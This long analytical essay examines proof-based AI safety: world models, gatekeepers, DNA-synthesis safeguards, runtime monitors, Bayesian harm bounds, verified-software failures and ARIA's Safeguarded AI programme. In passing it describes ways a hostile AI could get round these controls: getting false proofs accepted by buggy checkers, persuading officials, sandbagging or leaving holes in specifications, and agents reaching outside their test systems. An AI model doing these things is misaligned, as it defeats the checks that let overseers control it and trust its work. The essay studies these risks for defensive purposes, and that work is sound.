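The proof works again. If an hour starts at 8 or below, the rain adds at most 2, and the level ends at or below 10. If an hour starts between 8 and 10, the rain adds at most 2 and the emergency drain removes 2, so the level ends no higher than it started. Either way, the next hour starts at or below 10. (To rule out an overflow in the middle of an hour, the model also has to assume that the rain never falls faster than the emergency drain can remove it. Otherwise 2 units could fall on a full tank in the first minute.)

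Allowing for rain made the model more accurate, but the proof no longer worked, even though a tank in a dry region might never overflow. So a cautious model can make it impossible to prove that a safe system is safe. But engineers can respond by changing the tank. Omohundro makes this point in reply to critics who say that reality is too complicated to model. Chip designers, for example, follow rules that make their chips predictable.

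The redesign has drawbacks. In dry weather the tank now never fills above 8, which wastes a fifth of its capacity. The emergency drain is also now part of the trusted base, and leaves might block both drains at once.

The proof also depends on the figure of 2 for the rain. Suppose this is the most that has fallen in any hour in the past 50 years. If every year is alike, the chance that next year will break the record is one in 51, or about 2 per cent. That estimate is unreliable if the climate is changing. The engineer could assume 4 to be safer, but then the gatekeeper would have to stop filling the tank at 6, and the emergency drain would have to be twice as big.

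*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) argues that people can narrow the gap between a model and the world but can't certify that they have closed it. Anyone who adds detail to a model then has to show that the larger model leaves out nothing important, and a model that is good enough today may not be tomorrow. The paper allows an exception where people have explicitly bounded the part of the world that matters. A lid on the tank is a rough example of such a boundary, although somebody still has to check that it works.

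Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that in many of the most worrying scenarios, an AI carries out complicated plans with high reliability, which it could do only if the world were fairly predictable. They conclude that if AI can become that dangerous, good enough world models must be possible. This doesn't follow, because attackers and defenders need different models. A burglar needs to know about one unlocked window, but someone who wants to prove a house secure has to know about every way in. Even if an AI has an excellent model of the world, people may not be able to extract or check it.

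### The dispute over DNA synthesis

People can build safeguards into the machines that make DNA, though not into the immune system. Tegmark and Omohundro discuss a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a deadly virus and hire a laboratory to make it. In their 2023 paper, they wrote that AI would not synthesise biochemical designs unless they were "provably safe for humans", and that DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety.

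Critics took this literally. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says it would require something like "a thousand years of progress" in microbiology, since nobody knows what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Dickson says the only precise way to predict what a new virus will do to someone is to simulate the virus and the whole body over several years.

A commenter on Dickson's article replied that nobody had proposed this. The 2024 paper suggests, as an easy early goal, machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. But it also describes an AI that could verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit, using a world model of how molecular structures relate to disease. The critics may have picked the most ambitious version of the proposal, but that version does appear in the paper.

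Omohundro says that he and Tegmark never proposed an automatic system for working out which sequences are safe. The proof would show only that a machine can't make any sequence that isn't on the biosafety board's permitted list. The proof would need a model of the machine and of anyone who might tamper with it, but no model of the human body.

Ammann thinks some biological questions can still be modelled well enough. To show that a virus can't infect people, she says, it is enough to check whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell by interacting with any protein on the cell's surface. If a virus had 10 proteins and human cells had 3,000 kinds on their surfaces, there would be 30,000 pairs to check, each requiring a model of only a tiny patch of cell membrane. This is far less work than simulating the 36 trillion cells in a human body. The check is sound only if it never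 misses a pair that would let the virus in. Ammann says the whole scheme is too hard for current technology.

These proposals would make different mistakes:

| Proposal | What it could miss | What it would wrongly forbid |
|---|---|---|
| A list of banned pathogens | Dangers that nobody has listed yet | Little, apart from legitimate research on those pathogens |
| Omohundro's list of permitted sequences | Mistakes by the board, and harmful uses of permitted sequences | Every harmless sequence the board hasn't approved |
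| Ammann's test for entry into cells | Harm that doesn't require a virus to infect human cells, such as poisons and crop diseases | Some gene therapies |
| Simulation of a whole body | Harm to people whose bodies differ from the simulated one, and to other species | Little, if anyone could do it |

A list of permitted sequences would seriously restrict research. DNA has four letters, so there are more than 10¹⁸⁰ possible sequences of 300 letters, and no board could review more than a tiny fraction of them. A laboratory that needed a new sequence would have to wait while experts judged it in the usual way. The proof would stop a rogue AI from bypassing the experts, but it wouldn't improve their judgement.

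To make her test forbid fewer harmless sequences, Ammann would look for an antibody against each possible threat and refuse only the sequences for which there was none. But this requires further assumptions, including that the antibody works and that patients get it in time.

Dickson is right about the proposal he attacks, but his argument doesn't affect Omohundro's list. Omohundro's version is much more feasible because it requires proving much less.

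### Monitors

A runtime monitor compares what happens with what the model predicted, and triggers a fallback if the two differ. Suppose the tank's engineers forgot about rain. In their model, a tank that starts the hour at level x, with an inflow of u, ends it between x + u − 1 and x + u. If the level ends above x + u, water must be getting in some other way. The monitor then shuts the valve and opens the emergency drain.

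If the gatekeeper never fills the tank above 8 and no hour brings more than 2 units of rain, the first wet hour leaves the level at or below 10, and the fallback keeps it there. The monitor works even though nobody thought of rain, but only because the engineers left a margin and no hour's rain exceeded it.

Hatfield-Dodds's objection that a real guarantee would make monitors pointless doesn't apply to a guarantee that holds only if the model is accurate. If the model goes wrong in one step out of a thousand, a monitor that catches 99 per cent of the errors in time raises the guaranteed chance of staying safe for a thousand steps from about 37 per cent to about 99 per cent. But the catch rate has to come from tests, and an adversary would look for errors that the monitor misses.

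Seshia and his colleagues suggest using a system's design to work out the weakest assumptions about its surroundings under which it is safe, and then monitoring whether they hold. For the tank with the emergency drain, one assumption is that no more than 2 units of rain fall in an hour, which a rain gauge can check. They say early work has done this in simple cases but that more is needed to make it practical.

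The fallback needs a model too, because a self-driving car can't simply switch off its controller on a motorway. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a car in an unfamiliar situation should follow a shorter list of safety rules, using a backup system that assumes less about its surroundings. Some dangers have no useful fallback. If a model wrongly predicts that a new virus is harmless, people may fall ill before anyone notices the mistake.

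### People

Human behaviour is the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a model of it that is both highly accurate and easy to understand, and note that such a model would itself be an AGI. They therefore propose listing what people might do instead of predicting what they will do.

Seshia and his colleagues warn that verification can become useless if the model allows for anything other people might do. On a two-lane road, an oncoming driver could swerve across the centre line at the last moment. If the model includes this possibility, no self-driving car is provably safe unless it stays off the road. If the model assumes that drivers keep to their lanes, a proof may be possible, but drivers will occasionally break that assumption. They would use probabilities where there is enough data to estimate them and ranges elsewhere. They point out that researchers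 have already used data from driving simulators to build models of drivers that are useful for verification.

Modelling a person is harder when the AI is trying to influence them. Suppose an AI exchanges messages with an employee who knows an important password. If the model includes everything she might do, it includes giving the password away, so no message is provably safe. The model could instead assume she would never do so, but that assumption might fail with a superhumanly persuasive AI even if it has held in every conversation she has ever had. Nobody has data on how people respond to such an AI, because none exists.

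A commenter asked Ammann how one would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Her post doesn't offer one and instead relies on limiting what the AI can communicate.

Tegmark and Omohundro would redesign the surroundings instead. They expect powerful AI to persuade, bribe or blackmail people, so they don't want a small group to have the power to cause a catastrophe. Secure hardware would allow a dangerous action only under conditions fixed in advance, such as the agreement of five officials. If an AI had a 10 per cent chance of persuading each official, independently of the others, it would have a one in 100,000 chance of persuading all five. But an argument that persuades one official may also persuade the others. And while this approach could protect a weapons system, it wouldn't protect a lonely person from manipulation by a chatbot.

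### Models that machines learn

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that people may not be able to write accurate enough models of very complex systems, such as the world economy, by hand, and that machines would then have to help. A language model could, for example, write the world model as a program that people can read.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested AI-written models of games and open-ended situations. Of 135 game models, 134 passed the mechanical checks, but only 28 exactly matched the reference model. An exact match is a strict test, since two models can look different and still make the same predictions. For games, the AIs tended to add things that weren't there, such as an extra level of bidding, while for open-ended situations they mostly left things out, such as one of the people affected. If a model leaves out a person, a verifier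 that uses it can't detect harm to that person.

Another option is to train a model on data. Yu (2026) surveys this field in *Towards Safe World Models* and concludes that accurate predictions aren't enough to show that such a model is safe. One reason is that a planner searches for actions that the model rates highly. Suppose a model is right about 99.9 per cent of 10,000 possible actions. If it wrongly rates one of the other ten as the best, the planner will choose that one.

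Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and another co-author of the 2024 paper, wants to deal with such errors by considering many theories of the world at once. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, show how to put a limit on the probability of harm when nobody knows which theory is true. Suppose three theories remain after looking at the data:

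| Theory | Probability that it is true | Chance that the action causes harm, if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 1% |
| C | 5% | 40% |

The average risk is about 2.3 per cent when each theory is weighted by its probability. But if theory C is true, the real risk is 40 per cent. The cautious approach is to use the highest risk that any plausible theory predicts.

Bengio and colleagues decide which theories are plausible by ranking them from most to least probable. They keep each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. Suppose theories A, B and C have probabilities of 70, 25 and 5 per cent. If α is 0.1, B stays because 25 is more than a tenth of 95, but C is dropped because 5 is less than a tenth of 100. The limit on the risk is then 1 per cent. If α is 0.01, C stays too, and the limit is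 40 per cent.

The guarantee holds because the chance that misleading data will ever push the true theory's probability below δ times its starting value is at most δ. So if α is smaller than δ times that starting value, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays on the list, and the highest risk on the list is never below the true risk.

But α may have to be tiny. Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms that explodes if it pays out too much, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. With 1,024 equally likely theories about the payouts, α would have to be below about 0.00005 for 95 per cent confidence. Explosions were frequent in their experiment when α was close to 1, but when it was close to 0 the system rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. This problem could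 be much worse with a realistic number of theories about the world, because at least one would probably predict harm from almost any action.

The guarantee also assumes that the true theory is one of the candidates. If none of them includes rain, no value of α will protect the tank. The data also may not distinguish a theory about when harm happens from one about when somebody records it, because the two make identical predictions until someone tampers with the records. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small enough α keeps both theories under consideration until then, so an AI could avoid tampering if it is harmful under the true theory.

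A practical system would have to estimate all this with a neural network, which makes its own errors. Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that the AI proposing the actions hasn't learned to exploit those errors.

Bengio's later work is about building a predictor that people can trust. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would estimate the chance that another AI's action would cause harm, and block the action if the chance was too high. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) that such a predictor is unlikely to develop hidden goals if its training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions. To cause serious harm, it would have to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many questions. They prove that, under their assumptions, training is very unlikely to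 produce a predictor that does this.

This addresses the worry that a learned world model might deceive its users, but the model could still be wrong. The guarantee is relative to what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data, and the paper excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse. An honest predictor can underestimate a danger that rarely appears in its training data. The paper lists requirements for a method of separating facts from people's claims, but doesn't give a finished algorithm. LawZero, the non-profit organisation where Bengio leads this research, acknowledges in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the argument rests on assumptions and isn't an absolute guarantee. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports that critics doubt the approach would be so solid in practice and fear that it will come too late.

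## How verified systems fail

Engineers understand computers far better than they understand viruses or people, so verified software should show what proofs can do at their best. People have attacked and tested enough of this software to give it a track record, which both sides cite.

### Attackers with full access

The best-known success is HACMS, a programme in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried to build vehicles that nobody could hack remotely. According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), it began by giving a "red team" of professional hackers six weeks with the source code and documents of each vehicle. The hackers found serious flaws in every one. They could take over a small quadcopter in flight by telling it to ignore its operator, crashing the operator's computer and then sending commands in the operator's place.

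Researchers spent the next 16 months rebuilding the quadcopter's software. They wrote much of it in a new language that rules out memory errors, such as writing past the end of the space set aside for a message. They proved that the whole system, about 80,000 lines, had no such errors and would discard any message that was malformed or came from someone without the right credentials. They also proved that every valid message the quadcopter received would eventually reach its motor controller. The red team got another six weeks with the new source code and couldn't break in.

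For the next, harder test, the researchers added a computer running seL4, the verified kernel, to separate the critical software from an ordinary Linux system with an unverified camera program. The red team started with full control of the Linux side, as if it had already broken in. After six weeks it still couldn't break out of Linux or disturb the flight. In one test it destroyed the camera software mid-flight, and the quadcopter kept flying. Boeing engineers set up a helicopter similarly, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

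In the last phase, verified software kept the helicopter inside a permitted area even when a maintenance worker playing a traitor loaded malware onto it.

The quadcopter tests are good evidence that proofs can help against skilled attackers. But the original quadcopter had no security at all, so a careful rewrite without proofs would also have made it much harder to hack. The programme also assumed that the hardware was correct and didn't let the red team attack it, so the tests couldn't reveal hardware flaws. Jamming the radio would still have worked, since the proofs covered only messages that arrived.

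### Compilers and random programs

Compilers allow a fairer comparison because verified and unverified ones can compile the same programs. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces does what the original program specifies. John Regehr, a programming-language researcher, and his colleagues built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and looked for differences in the results.

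"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) reports 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. It also reports a few in CompCert, a formally verified compiler. Six of these were in the part that reads the programmer's code, which the proof didn't cover. In one case, the compiled program wrongly evaluated −1 as greater than a number that could only be 0 or 1.

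Another problem was that CompCert's model of the processor left out a limit on one instruction, which had room for only a 16-bit number. As a result, CompCert sometimes produced the instruction with a number that didn't fit. The next tool in the chain rejected it, so nobody got a program that silently gave wrong answers.

CompCert's main developer responded to the earlier bugs by extending the proof to more of the compiler. Csmith then tested the new version for about six years of processor time and found no case where it produced wrong code. Fisher and colleagues quote Regehr's group as saying that CompCert was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith found no such errors.

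Later tests showed less of an advantage for verification. In a run of a million random programs, the verified compiler CompCert made no errors and GCC made one, which its developers soon fixed. In another million, CompCert, GCC and the LLVM-based compiler Clang all made none. Years of testing had improved the unverified compilers until this test could no longer distinguish them from CompCert. This doesn't show that they are equally safe, because an attacker doesn't choose programs at random.

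### Sixteen bugs around the proofs

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data, so that the service can survive if one of them crashes. The rules they follow to keep the copies consistent are called a protocol, and programmers often get these rules wrong. The researchers found 16 bugs:

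| Where the bugs were | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Unverified code linking the verified part to the network and disk | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |

Most of the bugs arose because the verified code relied on assumptions that the code around it did not satisfy. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose messages or deliver them twice. If an old update arrived a second time, it could overwrite a newer one. Verdi's server was written as if each request would arrive in one piece, and it crashed if it received only part of one. A user could also hide a second command inside a request, which made the server return the wrong values for later requests.

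Bugs in IronFleet's tools could cause its build program to approve any program, including one that asserted a falsehood. The build program read the verifier's report only as far as the line that gave the number of errors. If the prover crashed, that line could still report none, and the build program never read the next line, which reported that the prover had crashed. The copy of the prover that came with IronFleet did crash, because somebody had packaged it with incompatible libraries.

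IronFleet's specification allowed the system to carry out the same request twice, which would matter if the request was to transfer money. The developers said they already knew this and didn't consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness didn't require each request to run exactly once.

Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months without finding a bug in the verified systems' protocols. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs. They attribute the difference to redundancy, because a mistake in verified code survives only if the specification or the verifier has a matching mistake.

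This supports verification, though only 12 of the 555 bugs in the sample, about 2 per cent, were protocol bugs. About 70 per cent were in storage and management tools. Verifying only the protocols would have left nearly all the reported bugs in place, although a protocol bug may do more damage than most. The bug counts for the verified and unverified systems aren't directly comparable, because the unverified ones had many more features and users.

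### A zip file and some false theorems

AI has since made it easier to write proofs and to look for flaws in the systems that check them. In 2026, several flaws turned up in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant.

In April, *Who watches the watchers* reported the results of fuzzing lean-zip, a verified program for handling compressed files. Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of strange inputs to see whether it fails. A malformed file of only 156 bytes could make the program write past the end of its memory. The size recorded in the file was 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest number that fits in 64 bits. When Lean's supporting code added room for a short header, the total passed that limit and wrapped round to a small number, so the code set aside only 23 bytes. Lean-zip's own file-reading code, for which nobody had written a specification, also used the recorded size without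 checking it, so an attacker could make the program stop working.

Neither bug contradicted a theorem about lean-zip. The flaws in Lean's kernel, the program that checks its proofs, were more serious for proof-based safety. On 22 July Lean (2026) announced a fix for a bug that could make the kernel accept any theorem, even a false one. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, an attacker had to run a malicious program alongside the kernel, and an attacker who could do that already had simpler ways to cheat. The bug didn't affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest.

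Six days later Lean (2026) announced a fix for another bug, which did get past comparator. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian quotes the developers' account. On 25 July Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it only because of the bug. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers had a fix ready an hour later.

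A separate checker called nanoda didn't have this bug, but it had a different one, since fixed. Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Using two checkers still helps, because an attacker must find a bug in each, but it doesn't guarantee that an accepted proof is valid.

In September 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits showed Lean accepting an absurdly short proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem as correct in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. This time the flaw was in a function that extracts part of a text string, not in the kernel. The firm came across it while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new way of reviewing code.

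Tegmark and Omohundro's argument relies on the fact that even a superintelligent AI can't prove a falsehood. Bugs in a proof checker don't contradict that, but a gatekeeper acts on what its checker accepts, and an AI may be able to get a false proof accepted. Fixing such a bug in an hour is impressive, but that would be too slow if a hostile AI found it first. The seL4 developers regard a mistake in their proof checker as one of their least likely problems, which is reasonable for a proof that people wrote in good faith. The case for a very small checker like Metamath's is much stronger when the proof's author may be hostile.

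### What the seL4 proof assumes about hardware

Besides correct start-up code, the seL4 proof depends on these main assumptions:

- The hardware works as its manual describes, within its normal operating conditions, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The hand-written assembly code correctly manages the processor's caches (small, fast stores of recently used data) and its tables of memory addresses.
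- Other devices that can write directly to memory, such as network cards, are either absent or well behaved.
- For the proof that secrets don't leak, the model includes every channel through which information could escape.

The developers acknowledge that the last of these is false, because their model leaves out time. The proof still shows that secrets can't leak through the channels in the model.

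An attack called Rowhammer breaks the assumption that hardware works as specified. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge, which the chip has to refresh many times a second. If a program rapidly and repeatedly reads one row of cells, it can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows before the next refresh and flip some of their bits. Researchers who tested 129 memory modules in 2014 caused errors in 110 of them. In 2015 researchers at Google used an ordinary program to take control of a computer by flipping bits in the tables that record which memory each program may use.

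Suppose the water tank's gatekeeper stores its limit of 10 in binary, as 1010. If one bit flips, making the number 1110, the limit rises to 14. The program is still the one in the proof, and the attacker has only read memory that it had permission to read. But the proof assumed that a stored number changes only when an instruction changes it.

Engineers can reduce the risk with memory that detects errors. The usual kind corrects one flipped bit in each group of 64 and detects two, but three can go unnoticed.

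Timing attacks can defeat a verified program even when the hardware works correctly. Suppose a program checks an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stops at the first mistake, and someone proves that its answer reveals only whether the password was right. With 26 possible letters in each position, an attacker who sees only the answers might need about 209 billion guesses. But the program takes slightly longer when the first letter is correct, so an attacker who can time it precisely can find that letter in at most 26 guesses. Repeating this for each position reveals the whole password in at most 208 guesses.

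To keep a password check's running time from revealing the password, a programmer can make it always compare all eight letters, and can prove that the number of steps no longer depends on the password. The time each step takes is harder to model, because it depends on caches and other features that manufacturers don't fully document. In 2018 researchers showed that many processors leak secrets because they run instructions ahead of time, based on a guess about what the program will do next. When the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but it leaves traces in the cache that another program can detect by timing its own memory accesses.

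In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro says that hardware must not leak signals to an adversary's sensors, and that designers should prove their systems safe against every adversary in a specified class. Such a proof would be valuable against known attacks. But somebody has to specify the class, and before 2014 hardly anyone would have thought to include an adversary who can flip bits in memory by reading from it.

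### Adding the assumptions to the bound

Suppose a proof shows that the chance of harm is at most one in a billion if all its assumptions are true. If any assumption is false, the proof sets no limit on that chance. The overall chance of harm is therefore at most one in a billion plus the chance that at least one assumption is false.

Suppose a proof shows that a system's chance of failure is at most one in a billion if its assumptions are true. If there is a 1 per cent chance that an assumption is false, the total chance of failure is at most 1.0000001 per cent, or about 1 per cent in practice. Improving the proof's bound to one in a trillion would still leave the total at about 1 per cent, whereas halving the chance of a false assumption would roughly halve it. The risk also grows with the number of assumptions. With 20 assumptions, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of being false, the chance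 that at least one is false could be as high as 2 per cent.

A 1 per cent chance of a false assumption adds at most 1 percentage point to the risk of harm, and may add much less. If only one false assumption in 20 leads to harm, it adds 0.05 percentage points. That might be a fair estimate for a machine that nobody is attacking, but a capable adversary would search for the false assumption and use it, which could bring the added risk close to the full percentage point.

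Proving a program correct can still be well worth the effort. If an unverified program has a 50 per cent chance of containing a flaw an attacker could exploit, and proving it correct reduces this to 1 per cent, the risk falls by a factor of 50.

A proof's guarantee can be only as strong as the evidence for its assumptions. An engineer can estimate how often a sensor fails by testing it many times, but no such test can establish that memory chips have no undiscovered weakness.

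### A shorter list of things to check

Supporters of proofs reply that a proof confines the possible errors to a short list that people can audit and monitor. The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found support the claim that the list is short. All of them were at the edges of the verified code, in components that typically had only a few hundred lines. The team's tests for those components could detect 13 of the 16 bugs without testing the verified code. This partly answers Hatfield-Dodds's complaint in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a proof only moves the problem, because in these systems the problem moved to a much smaller amount of code.

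Past failures give less support to the claim that the list of assumptions is explicit. Some of the failed assumptions were about resources that the verified code used but nobody had mentioned. A written list of IronFleet's assumptions would probably not have had an entry for a build program that stops reading too early. Even the seL4 developers' unusually careful list has only a general entry for hardware, which covers every undiscovered physical effect.

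Monitoring helps with some assumptions more than others. A server can number its messages and detect when one arrives twice, and error-detecting memory can report a flipped bit. But the theft of a secret may leave no trace. In 2014, researchers discovered Heartbleed, a bug in widely used encryption software, and the owners of affected computers couldn't tell whether anyone had used it to steal their keys.

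A verified program can cause harm even when it works as intended. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* imagines a program that sends a series of harmless-looking requests to a database on the internet and accidentally triggers an unknown bug there. The commenter thinks it is realistic to prove that a program behaves as its author wants, but proving that it can't damage anyone else's system would require a model of every system it might contact, including their bugs.

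Some AI agents reached outside systems during tests in 2026, and their developers blamed misconfigured test environments. A proof about the code alone would not have covered how those environments were configured.

### Is this the machine in the proof?

Dalrymple and colleagues want certificates that anyone can check without having to trust much else. Dickson objects that a buyer who checks the proof for a DNA synthesiser still can't tell whether it describes the actual machine, which might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor. Finding out might require taking the machine apart and comparing every circuit with secret design documents, which would create its own security problems. A chatbot's users can't inspect the hardware at all, because they never see the computer it runs on. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would need intensive and continuous inspections, which he doubts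 the leading AI companies would accept.

Ammann replies that cryptography can connect a certificate to a particular system. One common method works like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside each chip and publishes a matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the program it is about to run. Changing even one character of the program would almost certainly change the fingerprint.
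3. A user sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and the fingerprint with its secret key. (The random number stops a cheat from replaying an old answer.)
4. The user checks the signature with the public key, and compares the fingerprint with the one in the proof certificate.

This answers Dickson's objection about software, even for a remote computer. For the physical parts, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest hardware that erases its keys when it detects tampering. If someone opens the case, the chip can no longer sign anything, so the user knows something is wrong.

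The method has assumptions too. The manufacturer must have built the chip to the published design and kept no copies of the keys. The sensors must detect every way of getting in, including ways nobody has tried yet. The signature scheme must be secure. Cryptographers believe the standard schemes are secure but haven't proved it. The key must not leak. In 2018 researchers used the same kind of timing trace in the cache to extract signing keys from Intel processors that were supposed to protect them. Someone with such a key could make an ordinary computer pass for a protected one. Ammann accepts that people would need to be able to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

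Inspections would still be needed, but perhaps fewer than Dickson expects. A buyer could take chips at random from a large delivery and destroy them to examine their circuits. If 5 per cent of the chips had a backdoor, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. Sampling works against a careless or greedy manufacturer, but it would probably miss a single altered chip meant for a particular customer.

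Omohundro has suggested that rivals inspect each other using sensors proven to transmit nothing unless they detect a specified violation. A government could let a rival's sensors into its data centre without giving away its other secrets. He says he doesn't yet understand very well how such arrangements would work. The rival would also have to be sure that the sensors were the ones the proof describes.

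Verifying that a chip is genuine also doesn't prove that it controls the machine. The tank's gatekeeper could run on a genuine chip with an unbroken seal and a valid signature while somebody fills the tank with a hose. An inspector has to look at the tank to rule that out.

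## What attempts to build provably safe systems have shown

Guaranteed safe AI has hardly any track record, unlike verified software. ARIA, the British research agency, set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to test the approach, with Dalrymple as its first director. The programme began in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027, but ARIA has already abandoned a large part of the original plan.

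### What ARIA set out to show

ARIA wanted to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees of safety. The aim was partly political. According to Ammann, successful demonstrations would help build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

The work had three parts. Researchers would create languages and software for writing world models, specifications and proofs. A non-profit would get £18 million, about 30 per cent of the budget, to develop AI that could use these tools. Other teams would apply the resulting gatekeepers to energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

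These applications would have been a good test because they depend on things outside a computer. Verifying an AI that runs an energy network requires a model of how demand changes and how power lines fail. If guarantees based on such a model had held for a year on a real network, critics such as Dickson would have had an example to answer.

### How the plan changed

ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals for the £18 million. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, it cancelled the competition. Dalrymple explains the decision in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He had told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably choose none of the applicants. The technology officer suggested stopping the competition immediately, which Dalrymple hadn't realised was possible. He quickly agreed,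 and so did the chief executive.

His reason was that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected models to be by then. He now expected commercial models to acquire many of the abilities that the £18 million was supposed to pay for, so a separate team seemed much less valuable.

Ammann, by then the director, published a new plan in May 2026 and added a second reason, that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time. ARIA had hoped its demonstrations would help bring about such an agreement, so they could now achieve less.

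Ammann's programme had also cancelled the next round of funding for physical applications, for a slightly different reason. ARIA had planned to demonstrate a much safer way of offering AI to users than a general-purpose chat service. The plan assumed that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available, and ARIA concluded that rapid progress had disproved this. A gatekeeper can stop a power company's own AI from causing a blackout, but it doesn't restrain an attacker who uses a different AI against the company.

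ARIA stopped funding the AI because it expected to get the AI anyway, and its other reasons concern whether people will agree to use gatekeepers. None of this shows that gatekeepers don't work. But people's refusal to use them would be a serious problem for a safety method that depends on everyone adopting it, and Tegmark and Omohundro's original proposal depends on this more than most.

### From energy networks to firewalls

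ARIA moved the £18 million into the tools and chose cybersecurity for its first demonstrations. Dalrymple's leading idea was a verified firewall for connections between two points on the open internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent their messages along dedicated wires, but many now use the internet, where attackers can reach them. For example, if a control room sends commands to a distant pump, a proof could show that the firewall at the pump discards every message that doesn't carry the control room's credentials.

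Dalrymple gave two reasons for the change of subject. The first was that if AI transforms society sooner than expected, the programme has to have an effect sooner, and people get results faster in information technology than in physical industries. He also wanted tools to help people oversee AI systems that carry out long research projects on their own.

Ammann describes the new goal as societal resilience, which means making society harder to damage, no matter who attacks it. This is close to what Dougherty and Omohundro recommended, and it doesn't require a treaty.

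Other organisations are moving in the same direction as ARIA. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It recommends verification because it can remove whole classes of weaknesses instead of fixing them one at a time, but says verification can't eliminate every risk. In June 2026 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a report on whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) invites the public to vote on statements about that question. DARPA, which funded the hacker-resistant quadcopter, is funding more pilot projects until 2028 to find out what formal methods cost and how much they help.

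*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, a forum post, reports that several charities have asked its author how to fund verification before AI-driven cybercrime gets out of control. The post also says that some industries may be slow to benefit, because medical devices are subject to rules about software updates and some operators would rather put up with constant attacks than switch a system off to repair it. A firewall has an advantage because its owner can put it in front of an old machine without changing the machine's software.

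### Right about automation, less ambitious about scope

Supporters of proofs can take ARIA's change of plan as evidence that they were right about automation. Omohundro had predicted that general AI models would learn to write proofs, and Dalrymple was confident enough of this to stop funding a specialised alternative. In 2024 Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro listed projects for the proposal that Omohundro had written with Tegmark. They advised people to prepare for future AI tools instead of putting much effort into building systems with the tools then available. They wrote that a team might spend a year on software to control an industrial process, when in two years an AI might produce a verified version in an afternoon. By late 2026 AI could do this for a file compressor, though verifying software for an industrial process also requires a model of the machinery.

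The change also makes the programme less ambitious about the physical world. Verifying a firewall requires a model of a computer and its network connections, and even the critics agree that verification is useful there. The cancelled applications would have tested whether anyone can model an energy network well enough for a proof about it to be useful. That question was more disputed than whether AI could help prove theorems, which Dickson had already accepted it probably would.

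Ammann still wants to move on to physical systems such as energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, and asks whether there should be another call for applications in 2027. For complex scientific models, such as those of epidemics and the climate, she has the more modest aim of making them easier to combine and audit, not of certifying an AI that acts on them. She says that people may have to verify that such a model is consistent instead of correct. A model could be consistent and still wrongly predict that every infected person recovers overnight. This concedes much of what Dickson said about biology.

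Ammann also lists as an open question how far people can rely on the AI that does the work. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, ARIA's 2026 funding call states that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". That is true of finished proofs, because a checker can reject bad ones. But an uncooperative AI could still work slowly, claim that a true theorem is too hard to prove, or draft a specification with a hole in it. Ammann therefore asks whether it is safe to assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030. Proof-based safety is supposed to work even if they don't remain steerable, but building its tools may be much harder without their help.

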